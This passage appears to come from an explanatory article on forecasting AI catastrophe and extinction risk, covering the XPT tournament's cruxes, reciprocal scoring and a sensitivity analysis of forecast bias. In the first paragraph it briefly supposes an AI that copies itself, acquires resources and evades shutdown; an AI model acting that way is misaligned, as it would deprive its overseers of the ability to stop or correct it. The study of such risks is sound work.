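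The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Karger says that the sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. The institute expected the answer to narrow the disagreement between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

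The expected change is small partly because forecasters who reason consistently can't expect evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25%, gives an event a 20% chance, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. The participant's expected estimate is therefore still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). A question can narrow the expected gap between two camps only if they disagree about how likely the event is, and most of these participants' disagreement concerned later events. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% and 30%.

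Cruxes have one advantage over an offset, because nobody has to assume which camp is biased. The participants state in advance how each answer would change their estimates. But an answer in 2030 will justify only the small changes they specified. The institute leaves open how far a camp that was right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

Forecasters can also correct an estimate's assumptions about timing. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The experts who answered gave 2% and 6%. Someone who became sure that AGI would arrive by 2070 could replace the superforecasters' 0.225% with their conditional 1%. Most of the disagreement would remain, because the experts' odds would still be about six times as high, compared with nine times before.

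### Scoring people on their predictions of others' forecasts

Since the long-run questions won't resolve for decades, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. The idea is that people who try to work out the truth will reach similar answers, so the best way to predict others is to make a careful forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in a study of the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring.

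In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median estimate of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts, but that group had only five people.

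Giving these people more weight would lower the combined estimate a great deal, but there are good reasons to hesitate. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' views about equally well. The superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group whose members often discuss forecasts. A simpler explanation may also be that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those with unusually high estimates will predict others badly even if they are right about the risk. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk.

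Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that all participants share. If the true risk were 0.1% and everyone said 1%, a participant who predicted that the others would say 1% would earn a perfect score. The method may also become less useful with repetition. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a future tournament could start from the XPT's published medians and adjust them slightly, which would make agreement look stronger without any new evidence.

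### How large a bias would have to be to change a decision

Sensitivity analysis shows how large the bias would have to be to reverse a decision, without estimating the bias itself. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would reduce the probability of a catastrophe costing 1,000 units by a tenth. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability without it is above 1%, because 0.1 × 1% × 1,000 = 1.

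If a source's estimate is p and the decision changes at t, the source must have inflated the odds by a factor of

[p / (1 − p)] / [t / (1 − t)]

For an estimate of 10% and a threshold of 1%, this is (1/9) / (1/99), or 11. The decision stays the same if the estimate exaggerates the odds by a factor of less than 11. The table applies the formula to the XPT medians for 2100.

| Estimate | Inflation needed if the decision changes at 1% | Inflation needed if it changes at 0.1% |
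|---|---|---|
| Source in the example, 10% | 11 times | 111 times |
| AI experts, catastrophe, 12% | 14 times | 136 times |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe, 2.13% | 2.2 times | 22 times |
| AI experts, extinction, 3% | 3.1 times | 31 times |
| Superforecasters, extinction, 0.38% | Already below 1% | 3.8 times |

Some decisions depend less on the estimated probability than the dispute over it suggests. Hadshar reports that both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major risks. Replacing one group's estimate with the other's would probably not change that choice. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both risks were far too high.

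However, the threshold is a judgement, and no track record shows whether an elevenfold exaggeration is unusual. A correction as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters would not reverse the decision in the 10% example, but one as large as the effect in the public survey would reverse every decision in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that policies should also work if the risk is high. Precautions that require little sacrifice may meet both conditions. Halting AI development would sacrifice a great deal if the risk is negligible, so the case for it depends much more on an estimate that nobody can yet correct.
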